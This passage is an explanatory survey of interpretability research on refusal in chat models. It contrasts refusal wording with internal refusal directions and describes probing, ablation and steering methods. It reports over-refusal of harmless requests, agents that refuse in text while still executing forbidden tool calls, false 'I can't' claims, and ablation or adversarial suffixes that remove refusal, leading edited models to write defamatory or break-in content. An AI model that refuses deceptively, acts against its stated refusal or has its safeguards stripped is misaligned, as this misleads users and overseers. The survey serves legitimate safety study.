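# When a language model's refusal wording and its internal refusal signal disagree

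## What does it mean for refusal wording and internal refusal to disagree?

Chat models, the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes begin a response with "I can't help with that" and then help. For example, a model asked for a rude limerick about the user's cat might open with that phrase, add a sentence about kindness to animals, and then write the limerick. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) call this pattern "refusal then compliance" in *WILDGUARD*, a dataset and tool for checking the safety of chatbot exchanges. They told their human annotators not to count such responses as refusals.

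Researchers can look for signs of refusal in a model's wording and, if they have access to its internals, in the numbers it computes before and while it writes. Some of those numbers differ consistently between requests the model goes on to refuse and requests it goes on to answer. The two signs usually agree, but sometimes a model announces a refusal and then complies, refuses without the usual internal pattern, or complies when that pattern is present.

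Most experiments on such cases use open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, with between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The leading commercial assistants are much larger, so the results may not apply to them.

### How a chat model produces text

A chat model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. In an example from *Transformer Explainer* (2024), a teaching tool, "empowers" becomes "em" and "powers". Before the model runs, software wraps the user's request in a chat template, a fixed set of special tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Researchers often measure the model's internal state at the template tokens that follow the request.

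The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model central to the experiments in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026), has 28 layers and uses 2,048 numbers per token. At each layer, a mechanism called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then transforms each token's vector separately. Each adds its output to the vector it received, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation.

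Attention passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the last token of the prompt is the only one whose hidden state can draw on the whole prompt (*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, 2026). From that state the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which has about 152,000 tokens in Qwen3-1.7B. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give the example prompt "New Orleans is in", for which a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. A program then picks the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next token.

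Engineers split this process into two phases. *TokenGate* (2026) describes them as prefill, a pass over the entire prompt, and decode, which generates one token per step. Many of the readings in this field are taken at the end of prefill, before the model has written anything, so they are forecasts of the response. Each token the model writes becomes input for the next, but the procedure doesn't force the rest of a response to match its opener. When Kazei forced refusal openers on Qwen3-1.7B, only about a third of the responses became refusals.

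### Reading hidden states and changing them

A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each number in a hidden state by a learned weight and adds the results to predict a property, such as whether the model will refuse. Herrmann and Levinstein compare probing to inferring from a brain scan whether a person believes a claim.

A hidden state of 2,048 numbers is a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions, and a direction is an arrow in that space. A refusal direction separates refused requests from accepted ones. Researchers usually find it by comparing the average hidden states for two groups of prompts. The further a hidden state lies along this direction, the more it resembles the states of requests that the model refuses. An internal refusal signal is a reading on a refusal direction or a refusal probe that is typical of refused requests.

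Steering means adding a vector to a model's hidden states while it runs, to see how the output changes. Ablation removes the part of a hidden state $x$ that lies along a given direction. If $\hat r$ is that direction scaled to length one, the ablated state is $x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r$. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did both on 13 open-weight models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Ablating the refusal direction made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, with the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list three benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

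### Four combinations

Refusal wording is any text in a response that declines, apologises, claims inability or adds a disclaimer, whatever the rest of the response does. Refusal wording and the internal refusal signal can each be present or absent, which gives four combinations. The examples are invented.

| | Internal refusal signal present | Internal refusal signal absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Refusal wording present** | Asked how to shoot a portrait at dusk, the model apologises and writes that it can't help with shooting anyone. | Asked whether it will rain in Leeds next Tuesday, the model writes that it can't see forecasts, then notes that Leeds is often wet in November and recommends a coat. |
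| **Refusal wording absent** | Asked how to kill the weeds on a driveway, the model recommends boiling water, although its hidden states resemble those of refused requests. | Asked how long to boil an egg, the model answers: six minutes for a soft yolk. |

The refusal wording and the internal signal agree in the portrait and egg cases and disagree in the rain and weeds cases. They can agree even when the model's response is wrong. The portrait case is an over-refusal, meaning that the model refused a harmless request, here because "shoot" can also refer to something harmful.

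The limerick about the cat belongs in the top row, but we can't tell from its text alone which column it belongs in. The internal refusal signal may have been strong before the first token and faded as the response went on, or it may never have been there and the refusal phrase was a habit of style.

### Why two values are too few

The table's rows record wording, which can differ from what the response does as a whole, so two studies can label the same response differently and both be right. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, label a response an explicit refusal if any sentence in it says the assistant cannot, will not or may not do the task. The limerick response meets that definition, but Rao and colleagues would classify it as compliance. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, would too, because they judge only what a response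 delivers. They do so because models often announce a refusal and then provide the content, or agree and then withhold it.

Many responses are neither clear refusals nor full compliance. A model can deliver everything the user asked for but add a string of warnings, which is disclaimer compliance. It can also help with half of a request and decline the other half. Rao and colleagues count that half-answer as a refusal, while Li and colleagues code it as partial compliance, a category that made up 4 percent of the responses they collected from 16 models. A model may also say "I am not able to provide that" because the information doesn't exist, as when a user asks for Captain America's social security number and the model explains that he is fictional. Some responses refuse in substance, by not delivering what the user asked for, but contain no refusal wording. For example, Li and colleagues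 describe models that silently reinterpret a request as a harmless one.

Refusal wording is even less reliable when the model is an agent, meaning it can call tools, for instance to send an email or delete a file. *Mind the GAP* (2026) documents agents that refuse in text while making a tool call that carries out the forbidden action, and *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) finds that how often a model refuses in text is a poor guide to how safely it acts.

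The wording and substance of a response often change together. When Zhang and colleagues pushed the hidden states of Qwen3.5-4B away from refusal, explicit refusals fell by 8 percentage points and substantive compliance rose by about 7 points.

The table's columns are cruder than its rows, because a model may have separate internal signals that mark a request as harmful, mark an answer as unknown, and precede a refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined hidden states in three models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. At the last token of the user's instruction, the states grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. At the last token of the chat template, they grouped by whether the model refused. So when a model wrongly refuses a harmless request, its hidden state can group with harmless requests at the end of the instruction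 and with refused requests a few tokens later. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a similar split in a multilingual model. At every layer, the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests was nearly perpendicular to the change that accompanies refusal.

When a model declines because it doesn't know the answer, a different mechanism is involved. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a circuit in the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku that is on by default and leads the model to say it has too little information. The name Michael Jordan activates a "known entities" feature that inhibits this circuit. The name Michael Batkin, which the model doesn't know, doesn't activate the feature, so the circuit stays on and the model declines to answer.

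Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, studied questions that have no valid answer, such as the cotangent of −540 degrees, which is undefined. In 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, they found a direction that separates these questions from answerable ones. Its cosine with the refusal direction for harmful requests averaged 0.087, so the two were nearly perpendicular on average. Models with a readable signal that the question had no valid answer could still answer that the cotangent is 0. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) directly compares refusals from ignorance with refusals for safety on 213 matched sets of prompts. At every layer, the hidden states for the two kinds of refusal were less alike than those of the matched controls, but they could still share a component, which the paper also measures.

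"Signal absent" means only that one measurement, at one token and layer, fell below a threshold that somebody chose. A probe trained on refusals of dangerous requests may well read low when a model declines a trivia question because it lacks the answer. The case would then be classed as refusal wording without a refusal signal, even though a strong signal of another kind produced the response. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) also warns that a probe's failure to train properly is no evidence that the information is missing from the hidden states.

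### Three claims about a refusal phrase

Someone who trusts the words "I can't" may have any of three claims in mind, and they need different evidence.

One claim is that a refusal phrase predicts what the response will do. An observer can test this from text alone by collecting responses that open with "I can't", measuring what share of them withhold what the user asked for, and comparing it with the share among other responses.

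To show that a refusal phrase also reflects an internal signal, researchers need to examine the model's hidden states, and preferably use steering or ablation to test whether changing the signal changes the wording.

Another claim is that "I can't" is literally true, meaning that the model lacks the ability, information or tool it needs. We can check this by examining the model and its setup.

The refusal wording in the Leeds response is literally true, but it is a poor predictor of refusal, since useful advice follows it. The portrait response does end in a refusal, and the internal refusal signal is present, but its wording is false because the model could explain portrait photography. Arditi and colleagues report a real example of such a false claim. Llama 3 8B responded that it could not write a defamatory article about a US president, but it wrote one as soon as they ablated the refusal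 direction, so it had the ability all along.

Developers may not intend refusal wording to be taken literally. *SpecEval* (2025) quotes guidance for OpenAI's models that calls for "a brief apology" and "a brief statement of inability to comply" and gives "I can't help with that" as an example, so a model that follows it will write "can't" where a person might say "won't".

A model's stated reason for refusing can be wrong even when the refusal itself is not. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes a real conversation in which a model declined to scrape a website, saying that scraping "is unethical", when the actual obstacle was that it had no internet access. Li and colleagues code claimed incapacity, policy and ethics as separate grounds for refusing, which helps in such cases.

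### Signals and beliefs

The measurements don't by themselves show that the signal is what the model really thinks and the text is only what it tells people. A successful probe shows that a researcher can recover a distinction from the hidden states, but the model may not use that distinction, as Kazei notes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tests whether a model uses what a probe detects, in this case the difference between true and false statements, by breaking the probe into component features and disabling some of them. When the features were chosen partly for how active they were, disabling them flipped the model's behaviour in 17.6 percent of cases, nearly three times the rate for the features that best matched the probe's own direction.

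Steering and ablation answer this objection because they show that a vector affects the output, but calling the vector a belief would require more evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for a belief-like representation: it should be accurate where the right answer is known, stay consistent when a statement is negated or rephrased, work the same way across subjects, and play an appropriate part in producing the output. Steering mainly tests the last standard. Some promising probes have already failed on consistency. One method for reading truth from hidden states scored over 80 percent on common facts, but fell to between 40 and 60 percent once the test included negated sentences.

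Papers on refusal use mental vocabulary anyway. Zhao and colleagues write of a model's "internal belief" about harmfulness, and their evidence goes beyond probing. When they steered harmless requests along the harmfulness direction, the models tended to answer yes when asked whether the request could cause harm. This is good evidence that the direction affects judgements of harm in the output, but it tests only part of what Herrmann and Levinstein ask for. Du and Hu are more cautious. They define "the model knows" as shorthand for a signal that a simple linear method can read before generation starts, and they add that the model may not act on it. Claims about intention need the same caution, because a high reading on a refusal direction before the first token can be a good predictor of refusal without showing that the model intends to refuse.

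## How are refusal wording and internal refusal measured?

The simplest way to detect refusal wording is to search a response for stock phrases. Arditi and colleagues used a list of twelve, including "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "I cannot", and counted any response containing at least one of them as a refusal. Phrase matching takes very little compute and gives the same result every time. However, it would count a baking tip that begins "I'm sorry to say this dough needs two days" as a refusal, and miss a refusal in which the model changes the subject without apologising.

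A longer list of refusal phrases catches more refusals but also flags more answers that aren't refusals. Rao and colleagues built a detector from phrases they had seen in refusals, in English, Spanish and Portuguese. One entry is "September 2021", presumably because chat models of the time gave that month as the end of their training data. The detector would count a correct answer about an election in September 2021 as a refusal.

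### Phrase lists and judges

The alternative is a judge, a language model that classifies a response as a refusal or not, usually with the request as context. Rao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter judge called WildGuard and compared it with other detectors on 449 responses to prompts from XSTest, a benchmark that mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged responses that are refusals with the share of refusals that are flagged, and is 100 for a perfect detector. The phrase list scored 71.0, WildGuard 92.8, and GPT-4 98.1.

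Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found a smaller gap. Three of them labelled 450 responses to XSTest prompts by hand. On the 401 responses where the annotators agreed, phrase matching gave the same label as they did 90.0 percent of the time and WildGuard 96.3 percent. Leaving out the disputed responses makes a detector look more accurate, though. WildGuard's agreement fell to 89.5 percent when they included all 450 responses and used the majority label.

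Many of the disputed responses combine refusal wording with help. For example, when a user asked how to annihilate bed bugs, the model wrote that, as an AI, it couldn't give specific pest control advice, and then offered general information. WildGuard classified this response as a refusal, but the human annotators disagreed with one another.

Some researchers instead use a harm classifier and count every safe response as a refusal. This method is unreliable when the request is harmless. If a user asks how to kill a Python process, a refusal and a correct explanation are both safe, so both count as refusals. Llama Guard 2, a harm classifier from Meta, scored 64.1 at detecting refusals on the XSTest responses, which is worse than the phrase list. When Rao and colleagues restricted the test to harmful prompts, the classifier scored 85.0.

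### One response, different labels

A judge needs a definition of refusal, and definitions differ. Rao and colleagues told their annotators to count a response as a refusal if it declined outright, steered the user towards something else, or answered only part of the request. They listed six kinds of response that do not count:

- complete compliance
- refusal then compliance
- disclaimer compliance
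- hidden compliance, where the answer sits inside a story or a role-play
- incorrect compliance, such as a bath bomb recipe for someone who asked for a bomb
- correction compliance, where the model corrects a false assumption in the question.

Even with these rules, people sometimes disagree. Three annotators labelled each response in Rao and colleagues' main test set. Their agreement on refusal was 0.72 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. They agreed less about whether a response was harmful (0.50).

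Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, count a response as a refusal if even one sentence declines, whatever follows it. Their judge applies this rule consistently, with a kappa of at least 0.96 both when it relabels the same responses and when they compare it with another judge.

The table applies three of these rules to invented responses.

| Response | Phrase list of Arditi and colleagues | Rules of Rao and colleagues | Rule of Zhang and colleagues |
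|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for a limerick, the model writes "I can't help with that" and then the whole limerick. | Refusal | Compliance | Refusal |
| Asked how to pick a neighbour's lock, the model explains how to find a locksmith. | No refusal | Refusal | No refusal |
| The model translates one letter and writes "I won't translate the other." | No refusal | Refusal | Refusal |
| The model writes "I'm sorry to say this dough needs two days" and then the recipe. | Refusal | Compliance | No refusal |

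The three rules agree when a response says only "I cannot help with that," but they can disagree on hard cases like these. A study of mismatches will contain many such cases, so its results depend heavily on which rule it uses.

Arditi and colleagues scored responses for both refusal and safety. The refusal score records whether a response contains a phrase from a list of common refusals, and the safety score records whether Llama Guard 2 classifies it as safe. After they removed the refusal direction from Qwen 72B, the model wrote that it couldn't provide scripts for illegal activities and then outlined how to break into a secure facility, so its response was unsafe despite containing a refusal phrase. Gemma 7B, edited in the same way, responded to a request for a bomb with a harmless mixture based on baking soda and citric acid, without using a refusal phrase.

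The two scores can also differ across a whole test. After ablation, 1 percent of Llama 3 8B's responses to harmful requests contained a refusal phrase, but 15 percent were safe. So at least 14 percent were safe but contained no phrase on the list. Some of these may be refusals worded differently, and others may be failed attempts to help.

### Finding a refusal direction

To measure refusal inside a model, researchers first need a direction to measure along. Arditi and colleagues' method is the starting point for much of the later work. They ran their 13 models, which come from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, on 128 harmful instructions, such as a request for a guide to cheating in online exams, and 128 harmless ones, such as a request for two benefits of going to college. They then averaged the hidden states for each group and subtracted one average from the other:

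$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{harmful}} x_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{128}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{harmless}} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

The hidden state for prompt $t$ at layer $l$ and token position $i$ is $x_i^{(l)}(t)$. A difference-in-means vector is the difference between the mean hidden states of two sets of prompts. Arditi and colleagues computed one at every layer for every chat-template token after the instruction. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, which gives 160 candidate vectors.

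The reading for a hidden state $x$ is its projection $\hat r \cdot x$, where $\hat r$ is the chosen vector $r$ scaled to length one.

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers. If the harmful prompts average $(5, 5)$ and the harmless ones average $(2, 1)$, the difference is $r = (3, 4)$. Its length is 5, so $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$. The harmful average has a reading of $0.6 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 5 = 7$, and the harmless average has a reading of 2. A new request with hidden state $(7, 1)$ has a reading of 5, which is closer to the harmful average's reading.

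Ablating the direction from this state gives:

$$(7, 1) - 5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (4, -3)$$

The new reading is $0.6 \times 4 - 0.8 \times 3 = 0$. Adding $r$ to a state instead raises its reading. For example, a harmless request at $(1, 2)$ has a reading of 2.2, and adding $r$ moves it to $(4, 6)$, where the reading is 7.2. Arditi and colleagues ablated the direction at every layer and token, but added it at all tokens of only one layer.

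In this example, ablation goes too far because it leaves a reading of 0, while harmless prompts average 2. In *COSMIC*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) also tested a variant called affine concept editing, which restores the harmless average. Here it adds back $2 \times (0.6, 0.8)$, which gives $(5.2, -1.4)$ and a reading of 2.

Some papers report cosine similarity instead of the projection. Cosine similarity divides the projection by the length of the hidden state, which can reverse which of two requests scores higher. The cosine is 0.71 for the request at $(7, 1)$ but 0.98 for the harmless request at $(1, 2)$, so the harmless request gets the higher refusal score.

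### What the direction measures

The experiments give good evidence that these directions affect refusal. Ablating the direction in Llama 3 8B cut its refusal score from 0.95 to 0.01 and its safety score from 0.97 to 0.15. Ablation did little damage to other abilities. For example, Llama 3 70B scored 79.9 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, before ablation and 79.8 percent after. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, on which all 13 models scored between 1.0 and 5.9 points lower.

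Ablating the refusal direction didn't always stop a model from withholding harmful content, however. On 159 harmful prompts from another benchmark, an edited Llama 2 7B complied 79.9 percent of the time without its default system prompt, a standing set of instructions to be safe, but only 22.6 percent of the time with it. The same system prompt hardly affected an edited Qwen 7B.

What the direction represents is less clear. Arditi and colleagues found it by comparing harmful prompts, which the models nearly always refused, with harmless prompts, which they nearly always answered. The direction could therefore reflect harm, refusal or both, and Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it might stand for something like "harm" or "danger". Other researchers have since found separate directions for harm and refusal.

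In one experiment, Arditi and colleagues looked for the direction in four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Harmful prompts had high readings there too, although Arditi and colleagues describe base models as not refusing harmful requests. This suggests the direction measures harm. But Joad and colleagues cite later work by Kissane and colleagues (2024) that found substantial refusal in base models, which weakens the argument.

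The other experiment suggests that the reading follows refusal rather than harm. Arditi and colleagues found a string of nonsense text that, when added to the end of harmful requests, made Qwen 1.8B comply with many of them. The requests were as harmful as before, but their readings fell to about the level of harmless requests. Random text of the same length had no such effect. The test covered one string and one small model, so it shows that the reading can behave this way, but not that it usually does.

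### A score based on the first token

Generating full responses for every candidate direction would take a long time, so Arditi and colleagues chose between candidates by looking only at the first token. Each model family tends to open its refusals in the same few ways. Gemma and Llama usually start with "I cannot", while Qwen starts with "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". For each family, the researchers made a set $\mathcal{R}$ of the tokens that begin these phrases. They added up the probabilities $p_t$ of those tokens and converted the total to log-odds:

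$$P_{\text{refusal}} = \sum_{t \in \mathcal{R}} p_t, \qquad \text{score} = \ln\frac{P_{\text{refusal}}}{1 - P_{\text{refusal}}}$$

For Gemma and Llama, the set contains only the token for "I". The score is about 2.2 if "I" has a probability of 0.9, and 0 if the probability is 0.5. The score does not depend on what comes after the first token, so "I can do that!" counts towards refusal, as Siu and colleagues point out, while "Here's why I cannot help" does not.

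Arditi and colleagues ablated each candidate direction on 32 harmful prompts and added it on 32 harmless ones. They chose the direction whose ablation gave the lowest average score on the harmful prompts, provided it met three conditions. Adding it had to raise the average score on harmless prompts above 0, ablating it had to leave the first-token probabilities on harmless prompts almost unchanged, and it had to come from the first 80 percent of the layers. Some of the chosen directions only narrowly met the first condition. Adding the chosen direction gave an average score of 7.68 in Llama 3 8B but only 0.13 in Llama 3 70B, which is close to even odds.

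This method ties the internal measure to the wording that researchers later compare it with. If readings on the chosen direction predict whether a response will open with "I can't", some of that agreement comes from the selection method, which favours the direction with the most control over the word "I". The method would be unlikely to select a direction that mainly controlled refusals beginning with "Unfortunately".

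The direction does more than control a word, though. Arditi and colleagues excluded the last layers so that they wouldn't pick a direction that only produces the token "I". They also asked the edited Llama 3 8B to say "I cannot provide instructions on how to make a bomb", and it did, even though ablation had removed its tendency to refuse. The fall in the safety score shows that ablation changed the content of whole responses as well as their openers.

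### Choosing a direction without refusal tokens

Siu and colleagues designed COSMIC to choose a direction without using refusal tokens. It starts with the same kind of candidates, difference-in-means vectors from the last five template positions at every layer, but selects among them by their effect on hidden states.

COSMIC first finds the 10 percent of layers where harmful and harmless prompts look least alike. It then adds each candidate to the hidden states of harmless prompts and checks whether they come to resemble those of harmful prompts. It also ablates the candidate from harmful prompts and checks whether they come to resemble harmless ones. The best candidate has the highest value of

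$$\cos(\bar a_{+}, \bar b) + \cos(\bar a, \bar b_{-})$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the average hidden states for harmless and harmful prompts, $\bar a_{+}$ is the harmless average after addition, and $\bar b_{-}$ is the harmful average after ablation.

On eight models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, COSMIC's directions generally worked about as well as those chosen by first token. COSMIC has an advantage when a model's output doesn't distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Siu and colleagues created this condition with a system prompt that made models refuse everything. When they applied it only to the prompts used for choosing between candidate directions, COSMIC still found a direction whose ablation made Qwen2.5-7B comply with 90 percent of harmful test prompts, 1 percentage point lower than under normal conditions.

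When the system prompt also applied to the prompts used to compute the candidates, the figure fell to 55 percent. For Qwen2.5-72B, it fell from 89 to 17 percent, but for Llama 3.1 8B it rose from 63 to 84 percent. Siu and colleagues take such results as evidence that models hold a refusal signal even when their outputs don't reveal it. COSMIC may instead have found a harmfulness signal, because if a model refuses every prompt, the remaining difference between the two groups of prompts may be that one is harmful.

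The same concern applies to COSMIC in general. It scores a direction higher for making harmless prompts look like harmful ones, which a harmfulness direction could also do, so it doesn't separate refusal from harm. COSMIC does address the objection about first tokens, but it isn't completely independent of the output, because it rejects candidates that change the output probabilities on harmless prompts too much. Siu and colleagues also used phrase matching to measure how often the chosen direction induced refusals.

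Siu and colleagues also found that adding a refusal direction at higher strength doesn't always produce more refusal. They ablated refusal from Gemma 2 9B, then added a refusal direction back. At two and three times the standard strength, the model complied with more harmful requests than it had before the addition, so a reading twice as high may not mean a model is twice as close to refusing.

### Many directions with similar effects

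Models refuse for many reasons, and a single direction may not cover them all. Joad and colleagues studied this in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, using eleven categories of prompts. These included requests for hate speech, questions that treat the model as a person, tasks it has no tools for, and requests with missing information. For each category, they computed a direction from 32 prompts that a model should refuse and 32 benign prompts.

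In Gemma, some of these directions were much closer together than others. The directions for hate speech and for help with crimes had a cosine of 0.92. The direction for incomplete requests had a cosine of only 0.13 with a general safety direction. Sampling error doesn't explain the differences, because directions from different samples of the same category had average cosines above 0.95.

Despite this, the directions had similar effects when Joad and colleagues used them for steering. They tested Gemma on 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. With strong steering, each of the eleven directions made the model refuse 92 to 100 percent of the harmful prompts and 93 to 100 percent of the benign ones.

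The similarity is partly due to strong steering, since refusal rates near 100 percent leave little room for differences. At about a third of that strength, the model refused between 38 and 82 percent of the benign prompts, depending on the direction. Joad and colleagues acknowledge that the directions remain distinguishable at moderate strengths.

The clearer difference was in how the model refused. Joad and colleagues asked Gemma how to steal money from an old lady. When they steered it along the direction from questions that treat the model as a person, it responded that it was an AI and couldn't steal. When they steered it along the direction from incomplete requests, it responded that it didn't understand. They also classified its responses to 25 harmful prompts per direction. With the first direction, every response cited the model's own limits, and with the second, 76 percent treated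 the request as unclear. The pattern was weaker in Llama, where steering along the first direction most often produced refusals on safety grounds.

Refusals worded "I'm not able to" and "that would be wrong" can come from different internal directions even when the refusal rates are the same, so someone who only counts refusals would miss the difference.

The share of refusals that ablation removes can depend heavily on the prompts used to find the direction. Ablating any one of the eleven directions removed at most about 14 percent of Gemma's refusals. One of these directions, found using 32 harmful and 32 benign prompts from Rao and colleagues' dataset, removed 1.8 percent. A different selection of 32 harmful and 32 benign prompts from the same dataset gave a direction that removed 75.8 percent. Two researchers could therefore both report measuring "the refusal direction" in Gemma and get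 very different results.

Refusals of benign requests may need to be measured with a separate direction. Joad and colleagues computed one by comparing benign prompts that a model had refused with benign prompts it had answered. It had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.10 with the usual direction, which comes from comparing refused harmful prompts with answered benign ones. The benign-prompt direction was also less stable from sample to sample.

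### Evidence from sparse autoencoders

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find out why such different directions have such similar effects. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, which here contained 16,384 features. For each category of refusal, the researchers ranked the features by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones.

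The rankings overlapped heavily. In a middle layer of Gemma, all eleven categories shared 893 of their top 1,000 features. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusals share a core of features, while a smaller number of specialised features determine the style. On this account, the directions are different mixtures of features, and they all produce refusal because they all contain the core.

The overlap probably overstates how much the categories have in common, because ten of the eleven used the same pool of benign prompts for comparison, which would make their rankings more alike. The steering results are stronger evidence. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma with the average direction of just ten top features for each category, it refused between 71 and 100 percent of harmful prompts. Randomly chosen features had much weaker effects.

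The features are hard to interpret. Joad and colleagues had GPT-4 label each one from the prompts that activated it most. One feature's label was about missing input when those prompts came from all the datasets, but about malware and doxxing when they were all about crime.

Joad and colleagues cite earlier work by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), who found several independent directions that can each control refusal and that together form "concept cones". A cone contains every positively weighted sum of its directions. For example, the cone between $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ is the upper-right quarter of the plane. A hidden state at $(0.5, 4)$ lies inside that cone, but a researcher who measured only along $(1, 0)$ would get 0.5 and might conclude that there was almost no refusal signal.

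### Checking for false mismatches

When a response's wording and its internal reading disagree, the cause may be a measurement error. There are four common ones to check for.

- The reading may come from the wrong layer or token. In Arditi and colleagues' 13 models, the best layer ranged from about a quarter to more than three-quarters of the way through the model. The best position was the last template token in nine models but the fifth from last in three others. Position matters a lot: when Zhang and colleagues added harmful words to prompts, the change in hidden states at the end of the prompt predicted the change in refusal fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.65), but the change at the word itself barely did (about 0.2). Before relying on a low reading, researchers should check that the same layer and token separate ordinary refusals from ordinary answers.

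- A probe may detect the prompt's topic. If most of the harmful training prompts are about hacking and most of the harmless ones are about grammar, a probe can do well by recognising computer terms. It may also detect the opener that the model is about to write, as Kazei found. One check is to hold the topic fixed. Joad and colleagues rewrote unsafe prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, keeping the subject the same, and computed a new direction from them. Steering with it raised the number of refusals that cited inability from 6 to 26 out of 50. This suggests that the direction reflected the type of refusal, although two of their six rewrites had no such effect.

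- The direction may capture only part of a wider signal. A reading along one direction is "rank-one", meaning that it reduces the whole hidden state to a single number and ignores everything perpendicular to that direction. The direction that removed 75.8 percent of Gemma's refusals removed 95.7 percent of those on safety and policy grounds, but only 25.0 percent of those where the request was incomplete, unanswerable or beyond the model's abilities. If a model declines an incomplete request and has a low reading on this direction, researchers should also try a direction built from refusals of incomplete requests.

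- The label on the text may be wrong. A phrase list would count the bed bug response as a refusal because it contains "I can't". If its hidden states resembled those of answered requests, it would look like a refusal without an internal signal, when the model had in fact given some help. Labelling the wording and the substance of each response separately avoids this error.

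## Why can a model say "I can't" and then answer?

A model generates one token at a time, and nothing in that process checks that the rest of a response agrees with its opening. The output head, the model's final set of weights, turns the last hidden state into probabilities for the next token. Under greedy decoding, the program picks the most probable token. Suppose a user asks who won the village chess tournament, and "As" has a probability of 0.6 while "The" has 0.3. The program picks "As" and runs the model again with "As" added to the input.

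The new word can affect everything after it, but the user's question is still in the input too. An opener therefore makes some continuations more likely without ruling the others out. For example, "As of" can begin either "As of my last update, I have no information about the tournament" or "As of Sunday, the champion is Mrs Patel". Some openers have more influence than others; for instance, few sentences that begin "I'm sorry, but I cannot" go on to name a chess champion.

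### Questions a small model can refuse or get wrong

Kazei measured how much a response's opening words determine what follows, using factual questions that a small model may not be able to answer. A model that lacks a fact can decline or confabulate, which means giving a wrong answer fluently and confidently. Kazei's question set, ConfabQA, has 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Of these, 143 concern well-known facts, 153 concern obscure ones, and 488 concern events meant to fall after the model's training data ends. When asked one of the obscure questions, who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony, Qwen3-1.7B confidently named the wrong actor.

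Qwen answered 235 questions correctly, got 402 wrong and refused 147. All the refusals were on questions about recent events, and nearly all the refusals began with words like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023".

Qwen also graded its own responses, and it was sometimes generous in what it counted as a refusal. When asked who was US Treasury secretary in January 2025, it falsely wrote that there was none as of that month, and this was labeled a refusal. Google's Gemini regraded the responses with web search and gave the same label 87 percent of the time, but it classified 38 of the 147 responses Qwen had labeled refusals as wrong answers.

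Kazei trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the last prompt token to tell upcoming refusals from upcoming wrong answers. In Qwen, the probe was right 89.4 percent of the time. That accuracy is hard to interpret alone, because always guessing "wrong answer" would be right 73.2 percent of the time, and a question's text contains clues such as the year. Kazei therefore also trained classifiers on features of the prompt alone. The difference between the probe and the best of these shows how much the hidden state adds.

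| Model | Share of failures on recent events that were refusals | Probe accuracy | Best prompt-only accuracy | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.4% | 89.4% | 82.0% | 7.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.2% | 83.9% | 67.6% | 16.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 95.8% | 93.6% | 2.2 |

Llama's margin is no larger than the variation between test splits. Llama refused almost every question about recent events, so there were few wrong answers to compare with the refusals. On two other sets of trivia questions, a probe for Llama's refusals beat the prompt-only classifiers by 18 and 25 points.

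Qwen's margin over a classifier that used only the words of the question was 7.7 points with Qwen's own response labels and 3.9 points with Gemini's.

### What the probe detected

A probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and Kazei ran that direction through the output head to see which tokens scored highest. For Qwen, the top ten were all forms of "as", including Chinese equivalents. The eleventh was "there", the start of Qwen's second most common refusal opening. High-scoring tokens included "Regret", "Formal" and "Alas" for Gemma, and "I", "Given" and "As" for Llama.

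The probe was therefore mostly predicting the first word of the response. A high reading means Qwen is likely to begin with "As", and a response that begins this way may still contain an answer.

### Pushing the model towards a refusal opener

To test how much follows from the opener, Kazei steered Qwen along the probe direction with a single addition to the hidden state of the last prompt token, just before Qwen wrote its first word. Qwen then continued without further steering. Kazei tried this on 30 questions that Qwen had originally got wrong, 30 it had refused and 30 it had answered correctly.

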